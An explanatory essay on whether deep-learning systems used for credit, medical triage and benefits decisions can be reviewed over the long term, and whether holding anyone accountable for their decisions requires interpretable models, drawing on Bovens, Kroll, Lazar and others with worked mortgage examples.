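# Long-term ethical review of deep-learning systems, and whether accountability requires interpretability

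## What it means to review a learning system and hold someone accountable

Deep learning is a family of methods in which a computer program called an artificial neural network learns from examples how to turn an input into an output. Banks use such programs to score credit applications, hospitals use them to read scans, and public agencies use them to select benefit claims for closer examination. A system of this kind often stays in service for years, during which its makers update it, its users' reliance on it grows or declines, and the law on fair treatment may change. Long-term ethical review means assessing the same system repeatedly as these changes happen, rather than approving it once before release.

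People disagree about whether long-term ethical review of deep-learning systems can work and what it requires. Some hold that nobody can answer for a system's decisions unless a human can understand its inner workings. Others think that testing, good records and clear human duties are enough, and some doubt that lasting review is feasible with either approach. Much of the disagreement arises because writers use the same words, especially "accountability", to mean different things.

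### How a neural network comes by its rule

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A network that estimates whether a mortgage applicant will repay takes in a list of numbers, such as income, existing debt and years in the current job, which engineers scale to a similar range. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results together with a constant, and passes on the sum, often after replacing a negative sum with zero. For example, if income is 0.6 and debt is 0.5, a unit that uses only those two inputs, with weights of 0.9 and −0.4 and a constant of 0.1, passes on 0.54 − 0.20 + 0.1 = 0.44. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer after the first takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The last layer produces the estimated probability of repayment, a number between 0 and 1. The weights and constants are the network's parameters.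 A small credit model may have a few thousand of them, while large language models have billions.

No engineer picks the values of these parameters. Training starts from random ones, so the first outputs are worthless. The engineers then run past cases through the network, cases whose outcome they know. Say the network gives 0.3 to a borrower who in fact repaid. A formula known as the loss turns that miss into a single number. For a borrower who repaid, a common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the output, here about 1.2, and it falls towards zero as the output approaches 1. Calculus then gives, for every parameter *w*, the rate at which the loss *L* would change if that parameter changed slightly, and the training program moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

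new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is the step size. The program repeats this over many cases, and the engineers usually stop when the network no longer improves on cases they kept out of training.

Training produces a very large table of numbers, called parameters, and that table is the rule the system follows. It contains no line such as "refuse anyone with less than two years in the job". Each parameter takes part in many different decisions, so reading one by itself reveals almost nothing. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, describe the parameters as virtually incomprehensible to humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* gives the example of a refused credit card, where the applicant cannot tell how the system reached its output and the programmer does not really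 know which patterns in the data the network used. Some philosophers suspect that no method could remove all of this opacity.

People still shape the result. They choose the training cases and the inputs, decide what counts as a good outcome, and set the score below which the bank rejects an applicant. Programs built from hand-written rules can also be hard to understand. Beaudouin and colleagues point to the expert systems of earlier decades, which were built this way and grew so complex that their users could no longer follow them.

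### Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration at Utrecht University, defines accountability as a relation between an actor, which must explain and justify what it did, and a forum, which can ask questions and reach a judgement that may have consequences for the actor. People also use "accountable" loosely to mean more or less "decent", but Bovens wanted a definition that would let an observer establish whether accountability is present. The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional body, or a superior at work.

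Giving an account usually has three stages. A bank, for example, first has to give its financial regulator data about its lending, along with reasons if something has gone wrong. The regulator can then question the figures or challenge the policy behind them. Finally, the regulator judges the bank's conduct, and may approve it, fine the bank or order it to withdraw a model. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, since a satisfied forum has no reason to impose any. Consequences may be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, and they may be imposed by someone other than the forum. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone, for instance, can still expose mismanagement and leave parliament to press the minister.

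Transparency is not enough for accountability. A company that publishes a description of its model has been open, but no particular body can question the company and act on the answer. Bovens counts openness as a precondition of accountability because it may give the forum information. But published material can also fail to inform. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) mentions that when Reddit published code bearing on its content moderation, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to read it.

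Accountability in Bovens's sense is also retrospective, although an actor who expects to answer for their conduct will often behave differently beforehand. Approval before release is therefore not enough for a system that will make decisions for another five years, because most of the conduct in question has not happened yet.

In *Designing Accountable Systems*, Kacianka and Pretschner (2021) compare Bovens's definition of accountability with that of the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, who ties the right to sanction to a failure to inform or explain. Lindberg treats punishing someone for the content of a decision as a separate right. On his view, a bank that gave a complete and candid account of a discriminatory model would have met its duty of accountability, and any fine for the discrimination would need another basis. Under Bovens's definition, the forum judges the conduct itself.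 That definition is more useful here because ethical review has little point if it stops at whether the bank was candid.

Moral responsibility concerns whether someone's connection to an outcome makes praise or blame fitting, and philosophers disagree about how it relates to accountability. Lechterman reports one prominent view that nobody can be accountable for something without being responsible for it. He also discusses the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that an owner may have to answer for what a pet or a machine did without having been at fault. Her view is easier to apply to learning systems, which may cause harm that no engineer intended or foresaw. Legal liability is narrower still and mostly concerns who has to pay, so an insurer can compensate a wronged applicant without anyone explaining the refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*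 criticizes writers for often confusing liability with responsibility and so losing sight of answerability.

Writing on AI rarely distinguishes these things. Lechterman finds that hardly any two commentators use "accountability" in the same way. Some treat it as close to a master virtue, so that an AI system is accountable when all of its features are justifiable to everyone concerned. Others mean only that someone has checked the system against existing law, or that its performance is traceable. Some writers attribute accountability to designers and operators, and others to the software, because people can "sanction" a program by modifying or deleting it. This last usage stretches Bovens's definition, because people can delete a program without it justifying anything to anyone.

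More evidence can fail to resolve this confusion. Lechterman gives the example of the World Bank, which, according to one well-known analysis, is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Its defenders and critics can both be right and still disagree, because they have different groups in mind. The same could easily happen with a lender that satisfies its regulator every year but never gives refused applicants a usable reason.

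Lechterman proposes that for accountability to succeed, the parties must roughly agree on who owes an account to whom, for what, and by which standards, and whoever owes the account must be able to give it. Even then, he sees accountability mainly as a way to verify compliance with standards, which it cannot supply by itself.

### What a reviewer can learn about one refused loan

Suppose a bank's neural network gives a mortgage applicant a score of 0.47, and the bank refuses the application because the cut-off is 0.50. A reviewer could investigate whether the refusal was proper in several ways, which yield quite different information.

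Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model gets from its input to its output. It would be high if the bank had used a points score instead of the network: 20 points for income, 15 for savings, 10 off for less than two years in the current job, and a pass mark of 30. This applicant scores 25, and anyone can see that the deduction for the short time in the job caused the rejection. A model simple enough to read this way is inherently interpretable. But the reviewer still can't learn from it whether a clerk typed the income correctly, or who decided to deduct ten points for a new job.

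The terminology is unsettled. Beaudouin and colleagues treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms and instead distinguish a global understanding of the whole algorithm from a local understanding of one decision, though they note that some practitioners use the two words to mark that distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the causes that led to a decision from the reasons a rational agent would give for it, and responsibility depends on the reasons. A regulator would want an answer like "People new to a job default more often, and the law lets us consider that," which gives a reason, rather than "These weights multiplied those inputs," which states a cause.

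For the network itself, the bank can offer a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the network produces its output. One such method changes the inputs slightly and records how far the score moves. The result might show that the short time in the job lowered this applicant's score most. The reviewer can then discuss this explanation with the bank, but it is a second program's description of the network and could be wrong.

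Traceability concerns the history around the decision. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe it as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. A reviewer with good records might learn that version 14 of the model was running that day and that a risk manager had raised the cut-off from 0.45 to 0.50 in January. The applicant scored 0.47 and would have got the loan under the old cut-off. Even someone who understood the network's parameters well could not discover this change from them, because it was made outside the model. The records don't explain why the network produced 0.47 or establish whether raising the cut-off was right. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, treats this last question separately as justifiability,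 meaning whether the evidence available at the time warranted the step taken.

In black-box testing, the tester submits inputs and studies the outputs, without needing the records or the parameters. Here the reviewer could resubmit the application with three years in the job instead of one and see whether the score clears 0.50, then do the same with thousands of other applications to look for a pattern. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least this kind of access. Any behavior the test finds definitely comes from the system, the bank need not expose proprietary code, and the same test still works after the bank retrains the model. They concede that it does not show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous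 AI Audits*, give more weight to the method's limitations. Results depend on which inputs the tester thought to try, and a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased. They want auditors to have access to the model's internals and to information about how its developers built it.

An audit is an assessment against a stated standard, carried out by someone other than the system's maker or by an independent unit inside the maker's organisation. It may draw on any of the techniques above. Cen and Alur distinguish outside auditors whom the company hires from third parties whom it does not, such as a regulator or a journalist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal aimed at the largest AI developers, reserves the word for the more demanding practice it calls for, in which third parties verify a developer's safety and security claims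 with deep access to non-public information. For the refused mortgage, an auditor would first need a standard, perhaps a rule that equally creditworthy applicants must have equal chances. A single refusal could seldom show a breach of such a rule, but a few thousand decisions might.

### The bank case, and two questions

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an imagined dispute that involves most of these ideas. A bank uses a machine-learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues, alleging racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because it deliberately kept applicants' race from the algorithm, which was part of its reason for adopting the system. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily. Someone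 then submits ten real applicants who appear equally qualified to a separate panel of human judges. The algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

In this story, the bank is the actor and the court is the forum. The ten applications are a small black-box test. Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't say whether the bank retrained the algorithm while approvals fell or whether the applicants changed instead. The decline could therefore reflect more than one kind of drift, which is a change over time in a system's behaviour or in how its outputs relate to the world.

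Two questions about this bank are easily confused. The first is whether anyone can review a learning system repeatedly. A regulator who checked every six months would have to be able to make like-for-like comparisons between reviews, notice the falling approvals before a lawsuit exposed them, and get the bank to act. The second is whether the bank can properly answer for the refusals if neither it nor the court understands how the model produces them. In Lechterman's terms, the second question is what the bank must be able to supply before it has given an account at all.

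Whether a model is interpretable and whether anyone reviews it are separate questions. A lender could adopt an interpretable points score, simple enough to fit on an index card, and never check it after launch. Another lender could run a network that no one understands but submit it to the same outside tests every quarter, with a regulator ready to suspend it.

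## Does accountability require an interpretable model?

A bank that cannot say why it refused a mortgage does not seem to have accounted for the refusal, even if it kept perfect records and passed every test. That intuition lies behind many claims that accountability requires interpretability. Step by step, the argument is:

1. An actor that is accountable for a decision must be able to justify it.
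2. Justifying a decision means giving the reasons for it.
3. When a model makes the decision, the reasons lie in how the model computes its output.
4. Nobody can find those reasons in a model that nobody can interpret.
5. Someone who reviews the decision years later is worse placed still, because the model may have changed and the people who built it may have left.

If this argument is right, nobody can be accountable for the decisions of an uninterpretable model, and the problem gets worse over time. Premise 1 is close to true by definition, since Bovens's account of accountability includes a duty to explain and justify, but the rest of the argument is open to dispute.

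### The case for interpretability

Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose algorithm accepts white applicants and rejects apparently equally qualified black ones. They point out that the type of algorithm affects what anyone can discover. If it is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, it is judging people by race. If it is a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of questions that a programmer can read, an auditor may find that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born or once lived in mostly poor areas, making address a proxy for race.

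Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold that an algorithm which takes over work with a social side should meet the standards we apply to people doing that work. One standard is transparency. They imagine an applicant whom every bank turns down for reasons nobody can discover, even in principle. Another is predictability. Courts follow precedent partly so that people can draw up contracts knowing how a judge will treat them, and borrowers likewise need some idea of what a lender will reward. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also want auditors to be able to check the system. They fear that officials will hide behind it, because leaving its decision alone is safer for their careers than overriding it and taking the blame personally if they are wrong.

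Some of these concerns also apply to interpretable models. An interpretable model that the bank retrains every month could be less predictable to borrowers than an opaque one that it leaves unchanged. An official also has the same incentive to defer to a points score as to a neural network.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read, rather than run a black box and explain it afterwards. She also notes that "explanation" here means an understanding of how a model works, not of how the world works. "People who have missed payments are more likely to default" could describe how the bank's model makes predictions or how borrowers behave, and a forum such as a regulator would want to know whether it is true of both. Rudin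 also argues that readable models need not predict less well. If she is right, following her rule would sacrifice little. Even without that claim, one could accept the rule and tolerate a few more errors in exchange for decisions that people can check.

In medicine, the argument has been made on legal grounds. After a safety incident, the UK's Duty of Candour requires healthcare organisations to tell patients truthfully what happened and to apologise. Ibrahim and Hudson (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* that opaque systems can leave clinicians unable to meet this duty. In their invented case, a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department feeling unwell, lethargic and slightly confused. An AI triage system rates her as low risk for sepsis, so staff see other patients first, and hours later she goes into septic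 shock. A review finds that she had long been taking beta-blockers, which slow the heart, and that the model gave great weight to a fast heart rate. But the clinicians cannot find out why the system discounted her confusion, and the vendor refuses to disclose how the model works.

Ibrahim and Hudson object to what they call structural opacity, where a system's design rules out a meaningful explanation. They don't object to doctors being uncertain about why something happened, as they often are, because colleagues can still question how the doctor reached the decision. They conclude that there is a presumption against using structurally opaque systems in high-risk care if the systems foreseeably prevent clinicians from justifying what they did. The presumption doesn't apply to a system that predicts which patients will miss appointments, however opaque it is.

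The invented case supports a narrower conclusion, that a hospital should not buy a system it will be unable to examine afterwards. Much of the difficulty comes from the vendor's refusal. With access to the model, the hospital could enter the woman's record again with the heart rate she might have had without beta-blockers, then once more without the confusion, and see how the risk score changed. Ibrahim and Hudson's own standard for a meaningful explanation requires the main clinical features behind the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and the known error rates for similar patients, but not the network's weights. Re-running the record would help identify the features and ordinary testing can supply the error rates, so only the medical reasoning seems to need something more.

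### Four uses of interpretability in the bank case

A reviewer might want an interpretable model to detect a wrong, give reasons to the person affected, link the wrong to somebody's choice, or repair it. The argument that accountability requires interpretability could hold for one of these purposes but not another.

The bank's critics detected the disparity without examining how the model worked. Suppose that five of the ten test applicants were white and five Black, and that the algorithm accepted exactly five. If it had picked them at random, the chance of all five being white would have been 1 in 252. A court would want a larger sample and would ask who chose the ten, but it could settle both points without knowing how the model works. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, describe a similar case involving a real system. Obermeyer and colleagues used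 large, detailed data sets and some ingenuity to find that a proprietary health-insurance algorithm, applied to millions of Americans every year, was significantly biased against Black Americans. Yoon and colleagues think that seeing the algorithm's reasoning would have made the work much easier, which is plausible, but Obermeyer's team evidently managed without it.

Inspecting the model also reveals the cause, which is its use of address data. Black-box testing can sometimes find this too. A tester could submit one application twice, changing only the former address. If the score fell from 0.54 to 0.46 against a cut-off of 0.50, the address would have changed the decision. But the tester has to suspect addresses first, whereas an auditor reading a decision tree would see the question about address even if they had never thought of it.

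The tester also cannot switch an applicant's race, because the bank never gives the algorithm that information. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) point out that AI systems can easily reconstruct a sensitive trait from other data, such as shopping patterns, and that nobody can check for proxies for a trait that was never recorded. They therefore want the law to let organisations collect protected characteristics but use them only for testing. On this view, the bank's decision to keep race out of the system would have made its discrimination harder to find.

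The rejected applicant needs an explanation, which a statistic does not provide. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) bases the right on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put their interests and values to decision-makers and to adapt their conduct to the rules. People need this ability most in hierarchical institutions they cannot choose to leave. She argues that it requires both causal and normative explanations of the rules, and that institutions can provide them without an excessive burden. An applicant who is told only that she scored 0.46 cannot dispute the reason for her rejection, but if she learns that it was her childhood address, she can object that nobody should count it against her.

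A readable model would supply the causal part of the explanation Vredenburgh asks for, but only the bank can supply the normative part, by justifying a rule such as "former address in a poor area: reject". *No right to an explanation* disputes Vredenburgh's view, arguing that people have no right to explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but, as *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes, lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a right to explanation.

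To link the wrong to somebody's choice, the court would have to find out who put former addresses into the training data, whether anyone checked for proxies, and who saw the approval rate falling and did nothing. No model contains those facts, however readable it is. But knowing the cause narrows the search, since the court can question whoever selected the address data instead of everybody who worked on the system.

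Repair depends more on knowing the cause. If the bank knows that addresses are responsible, it can remove them and retrain the model, although it must test again in case the new model uses another stand-in. If it doesn't know the cause, it can still suspend the algorithm and return to human underwriters. That would stop the algorithm from doing further harm, but the bank would lose whatever the algorithm did well and could easily repeat the mistake in its next model.

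Even a bank that fully understood its credit model could fix it badly. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, imagines a credit system that underrates a minority group. The obvious remedy, raising the group's scores, could harm the group. If its creditworthy members do not resemble those of the majority, the extra loans may go to people who cannot repay them, and the defaults will burden the same community. The bank has to understand its borrowers as well as its model to foresee this.

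### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

According to Yoon and colleagues, the philosopher Alex John London argues that developers should put repeated validation of a model's results ahead of interpretability, which can even mislead. He bases this on medicine, where he thinks people overestimate how far doctors can explain their own expertise, a mix of anecdote, observed association and causal knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and a persuasive theory about how breast cancer recurs led surgeons to remove far more tissue than necessary until clinical trials refuted it.

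London's objection concerns premise 3, the claim that the reasons for a decision lie in the model's computation. A doctor justifies prescribing a drug by pointing to trials in similar patients, and nobody thinks this justification is incomplete just because the drug's biochemistry is unknown. If the same holds for a diagnostic network, the reason to rely on its output is its track record.

Yoon and colleagues concede much of this, but reply that validation can miss faults which inspection would expose. They cite an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly, but was detecting the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. A method for explaining the model's outputs revealed the mistake. An explanation can thus suggest a test that nobody had planned. Photographs of wolves on grass would also have revealed the mistake, but somebody would have had to think of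 taking them.

Yoon and colleagues also offer a thought experiment about blame. A validated AI system mistakes a patient's COVID-19 for a common cold, and the doctor sends the patient home without the hospital care and ventilator they needed. In one version the doctor cannot interpret the system, and in the other she fully understands its reasoning, including the flaw. She seems more to blame if she understood it. They rightly infer that interpretability is relevant to accountability, but that doesn't show that accountability requires it. They suggest that when the system is opaque, more of the responsibility may fall on those who developed and validated it.

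Interpretability can even reduce the scrutiny that developers face. Yoon and colleagues cite a provision of the US 21st Century Cures Act that exempts much clinical decision-support software from the rigorous testing required of medical devices, provided the software lets professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives a reply that matters more for the bank. He thinks London's point does not hold as a general rule, because it also matters how people exercise power and whether they have the right to it. We have reason to overthrow even a dictator who governs wisely. He accepts that patients may reasonably prefer an unexplained treatment that works better. But in medicine, researchers can measure results in trials, patients usually have grounds to trust their doctors, and both want the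 same outcome. He points out that these conditions are often missing when organisations use AI to exercise power over people. When a judge detains a defendant because an algorithm predicts rearrest, no one can check what the defendant would have done if released.

The bank is in a similar position. It observes whether the people it accepted repay, but never whether those it rejected would have done so. Its accuracy figures are therefore least informative about rejected applicants, who have the most reason to complain. The bank could learn more by lending to a random sample of people the model would reject, but it would make some bad loans. Few lenders would volunteer to do this, and their interests clearly differ from the applicants'. So London's defence of opaque tools is much more convincing for a retinal scan whose result later examinations can confirm than for a refused mortgage.

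### Whether other means would serve

Maya Krishnan, another philosopher, doubts that AI should have to be interpretable. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary in *Against Interpretability*, she argues that people who want AI to be "understandable" seldom specify whether they mean the prediction, the inner workings, or the justification for the prediction. Explaining how a model works does not justify its prediction, just as describing how a colleague's neurons fired would not answer someone who asked for her reasons. Interpretability is also a means to other goals, such as fairness, and Krishnan sees no point in insisting on it if another method achieves them. She does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

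The comparison with neurons is a real difficulty for premise 3, but it works best against large networks. When a decision tree rejects applicants because they once lived in a poor area, its computation consists of applying a rule that a bank manager could have written down and would have to defend. Describing how a simple model computed its decision therefore comes close to giving the ground for the refusal, while the same description of a network with a million parameters is very far from doing so. Krishnan's observation could thus be a reason to prefer simple models, which is the opposite of what she intends.

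Her point about means and ends seems right, and Grote takes a similar approach in *The Allure of Simplicity*, arguing that opacity in medical AI is a problem insofar as it may prevent a model from working in new settings, or prevent clinicians and machines from deciding well together. But whether explanation has a substitute depends on the end. A bank can measure and correct the fairness of its approval rates without looking inside the model. Vredenburgh argues that explanation has no substitute when the end is informed self-advocacy, and a refused applicant could not contest the reason for her refusal by reading the bank's fairness statistics.

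### The reasons of designers and operators

Kroll considers it a category error to call systems inscrutable, because the mystery lies in the conduct of the people who built and deployed them. Somebody chose the bank's objective, and somebody decided that the algorithm was good enough for mortgage applicants. A forum can demand their reasons. Kroll would ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how they know that the system in use meets the requirements. If nobody can answer because a firm simply ran a learning program over its data and deployed the result, he calls this malpractice.

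He expects less from explanations of individual outputs. A system can attach a plausible explanation to a wrong answer, and people tend to trust answers from machines too readily. Explanations also don't replace a judgement about what should count. In one of his examples, a model learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes and so to be better risks. A proper validation process would reject the model even if the correlation is strong, because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy.

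Yoon and colleagues describe a 2018 court case that shows how attention to software can obscure a human decision. A doctor prescribed a medically inadvisable combination of weight-loss drugs that decision-support software had recommended, and the patient died. A medical expert considered that the doctor had failed in his duty to judge the software's recommendation before applying it to the patient. The court initially ruled for the doctor and the software company after finding that the expert did not know enough about programming, although deciding whether a competent doctor should have written the prescription did not require that knowledge. An appeal later succeeded.

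Kroll's position is persuasive on who should answer for a system, and it weakens premise 3 considerably, but it offers less to the rejected applicant. The bank's designers had reasons for choosing a neural network and for leaving out race, but nobody decided to penalise a childhood address. Whether or not their reasons justify deploying the system, they may include no ground for refusing her. A forum could blame the designers for careless validation while the applicant still did not know what had counted against her. Kroll also admits that the people who need design information for a review generally cannot get it, and that good evidence doesn't produce accountability if the authorities fail to act on it.

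Lazar agrees that the duty to explain falls on people, but he derives it from political philosophy and thinks it is owed mainly to the political community. He argues that those who govern others must follow proper procedures and have proper authority, and that the community that authorises them must be able to tell whether they do. His example is a town that secretly appoints a hundred litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. A constable who orders someone to pick up litter cannot prove they have the authority to do so, and Lazar thinks the town has therefore failed to confer it. Explanations must be clear enough for a reasonably competent citizen to follow. They need not accompany every decision, but those in power must be able to produce them on demand.

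This duty does not require reading a network's parameters, and Lazar explicitly rejects the idea that citizens need detailed technical accounts of complex models. His example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically sent thousands of debt notices to people it classed as having received too much in benefits. A class action revealed that the scheme relied on an income-averaging rule it should not have applied. Averaging is simple arithmetic, so mathematical complexity was not the obstacle to accountability.

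Lazar still gives interpretability a role. He wants citizens to be able to check that a system responds to features that matter to the decision, and that a trivial change in the data would not reverse the result. He also imagines someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do well. That person seems less self-governing than someone who makes the same choices and understands them. A community that leaves its decisions to models that even scientists do not understand similarly gives up some control, although Lazar treats this as a matter of degree.

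### The comparison with human decision-makers

Human decisions, such as a loan officer's, are also hard to interpret. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Doshi-Velez and colleagues mention that people are notoriously inaccurate about why they did something, and that American courts cannot compel jurors to explain why they believed a witness. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues think we demand more from algorithms because we wrongly believe that we understand how people decide.

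In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reconstructs and rejects an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, so it is a mistake to be concerned that these systems should be more transparent. Even if the comparison is accurate, it is doubtful that the conclusion follows. If patients complained about hospital robots' poor hygiene and then learned that surgeons were just as careless, they would want cleaner surgeons and would not withdraw their complaint about the robots.

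There are also reasons to treat human and algorithmic decisions differently. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard for certain kinds of situation. Scale is one plausible reason for it. Lazar observes that a company supplying risk scores to courts can affect bail decisions across dozens of jurisdictions by telling its engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness, which no single judge could do. He also doubts that public institutions need access to anyone's private thoughts to explain their decisions. A benefits officer can show which procedure she followed, which evidence she used and who authorised her, and an organisation that uses an algorithm can in principle show the same.

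Zerilli and colleagues' comparison therefore counts against the strict form of premise 4, though it doesn't excuse opaque systems. If giving reasons required a complete account of the mechanism that produced a decision, no human official could be held accountable either.

### Explanation, empirical evidence and theoretical guarantees

Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, compare three tools a forum could use to hold AI systems to account.

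Their first tool is explanation, which they define more modestly than interpretability. An explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the outcome. It might list the main factors in a decision, establish whether changing one factor would have changed the result, or show why two similar applicants received different answers. None of this requires knowing the model's internals, but the explanation must be faithful, meaning that the outcomes it predicts match the system's outputs, both for the case at hand and for slightly altered versions of it. If the bank tells an applicant that her income decided the outcome, and her income then rises, she can reasonably expect a different answer. A regulator could measure how often explanations pass such a test.

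Explanation suits problems that nobody has fully specified in advance, where the aims are unclear or the inputs may be wrong. A mortgage dispute can easily be such a problem, since the parties may disagree about what fair treatment is. But building explanation into a system costs money, which may burden smaller firms, and requiring it may exclude a more accurate system whose patterns can't be broken down into factors people recognise.

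Empirical evidence measures overall performance, such as the number of incidents with an automatic landing system or the difference between a bank's approval rates for men and women once other factors are held constant. Some discrimination appears only in aggregate figures. The method works when people can define the outcome precisely and can tolerate some bad outcomes while they collect the data. It fits well with strict liability, under which a company must compensate anyone its product injures, whether or not it was at fault. American product liability law, for instance, lets an injured customer recover damages without a court examining how the manufacturer reached its design decision. But statistics cannot establish whether the bank wronged a particular applicant.

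Theoretical guarantees are proofs. People trust encryption because mathematicians have proved things about it, and a lottery is fair if it follows a fair procedure, even though nobody can explain why a given ticket won. Doshi-Velez and colleagues regard proof as the gold standard when people can state both the problem and the solution formally, which is rare. The bank could prove that its program never receives an applicant's race, but that would not show whether race influenced the outcome by another route, which is what mattered.

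An AI system stores nothing about a decision unless its designers arranged for it, so a later reviewer may be unable to explain the decision. A doctor who is sued, by contrast, can usually reconstruct her reasons even if she never planned to. If a court wants to know in five years whether a system discriminated by age, for example, nobody can identify proxies for age in data that never included age. But designers can make a system store its inputs, intermediate steps and outputs exactly, so that a reviewer can run the decision again. A bank that kept such records could give reviewers more to work with than a loan officer who has forgotten the case.

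### Where the premises hold

The argument fails at premise 2 when applied to detecting a wrong. A regulator can show that the bank treats black applicants worse before anyone has given a reason for any decision. Interpretability speeds up the search and sometimes reveals a fault that nobody would have thought to test for, but these benefits do not make it a condition of accountability.

The argument is strongest when the applicant asks why the bank refused her. Premises 1 and 2 hold here if she is owed reasons. Premise 3 is only half true, because the model's computation determines what counted against her but not why the bank thinks it may count that against her. Premise 4 is too strong, because the bank can often find the decisive factor by varying the inputs. Where that method gives unstable or misleading answers, premise 4 does hold, and the bank has a good reason not to let the model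 decide mortgages.

Premise 3 is mostly false when the task is to trace the wrong to somebody's choice. The relevant reasons belong to the people who selected the data, approved the model and ignored the falling approvals, and a court will find those reasons in documents and testimony. Philosophers who speak of a responsibility gap would add that sometimes nobody meets the usual conditions for blame, but a readable model would not by itself change that.

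An argument about giving reasons has little bearing on repair, because repair means changing what happens next. The bank can stop the harm without understanding the model, but it needs to know the cause if it wants to correct the model and keep using it.

Premise 5, about the later reviewer, holds for all four purposes if the bank has kept neither the model nor the data. In that case it also holds for readable models, because a reviewer can do no more with a points card the bank threw away in 2021 than with a lost neural network.

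## What changes between one review and the next

In the year between a regulator's reviews of a bank, the applicants and the economy may change, the bank or its supplier may alter the system, and opinion about what counts as fair treatment may shift. Any of these changes can make a system that passed the first review fail the second, and each calls for a different response. For example, fining the bank for retraining its model badly would make sense only if the bank had retrained it.

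### The same model with different applicants

Let *X* stand for what the bank knows about an applicant and *Y* for whether that applicant would repay a loan. P(*X*) then describes who applies, and P(*Y* | *X*) describes how likely people with given details are to repay. The bank's system is a function *f* that gives, for each set of details *x*, the share of such applicants whom the bank approves. If the system does not see which group an applicant belongs to, the approval rate of a group *g* is

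approval rate of *g* = Σ P(*x* | *g*) × *f*(*x*)

where the sum runs over all possible sets of details. The rate can move because the applicants changed, which alters P(*x* | *g*), or because the system did, which alters *f*.

A hypothetical bank's model approves 70 percent of mortgage applicants who have spent at least two years in their current job and 20 percent of those who have not. These rates are the same in both groups the regulator compares, A and B, and the bank does not change the model between reviews. Before the second review, a large employer closes in a district where many members of group B live, and many of them apply for mortgages soon after starting new jobs.

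| 1,000 applicants | Two years or more in the job | Less than two years | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, both years | 800, of whom 560 approved | 200, of whom 40 approved | 600 |
| Group B, first year | 680, of whom 476 approved | 320, of whom 64 approved | 540 |
| Group B, second year | 480, of whom 336 approved | 520, of whom 104 approved | 440 |

Group B's approval rate was 90 percent of group A's in the first year and 73 percent in the second. A regulator might borrow the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment regulation that treats a selection rate below 80 percent of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The bank would pass the first review and fail the second under that rule, even though it changed no parameters.

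To detect this, the regulator has to count real decisions by group. Explanations of single decisions would not reveal it. A member of group B who started a new job six months ago would hear in either year, correctly, that the short time in the job counted against them. A fixed set of test applications would not reveal it either, since the model gives them the same answers as before.

The measured ratio is also uncertain because it comes from a limited number of applicants. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the usual 95 percent margin puts the second year's ratio between about 0.67 and just under 0.80. With only 100 in each group, the same percentages would put it between 0.56 and 0.96, and the regulator could not tell a breach from chance variation. This is why Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, want auditors to treat the review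 of deployed systems as a statistical problem and keep estimating the risk that a system violates a stated constraint.

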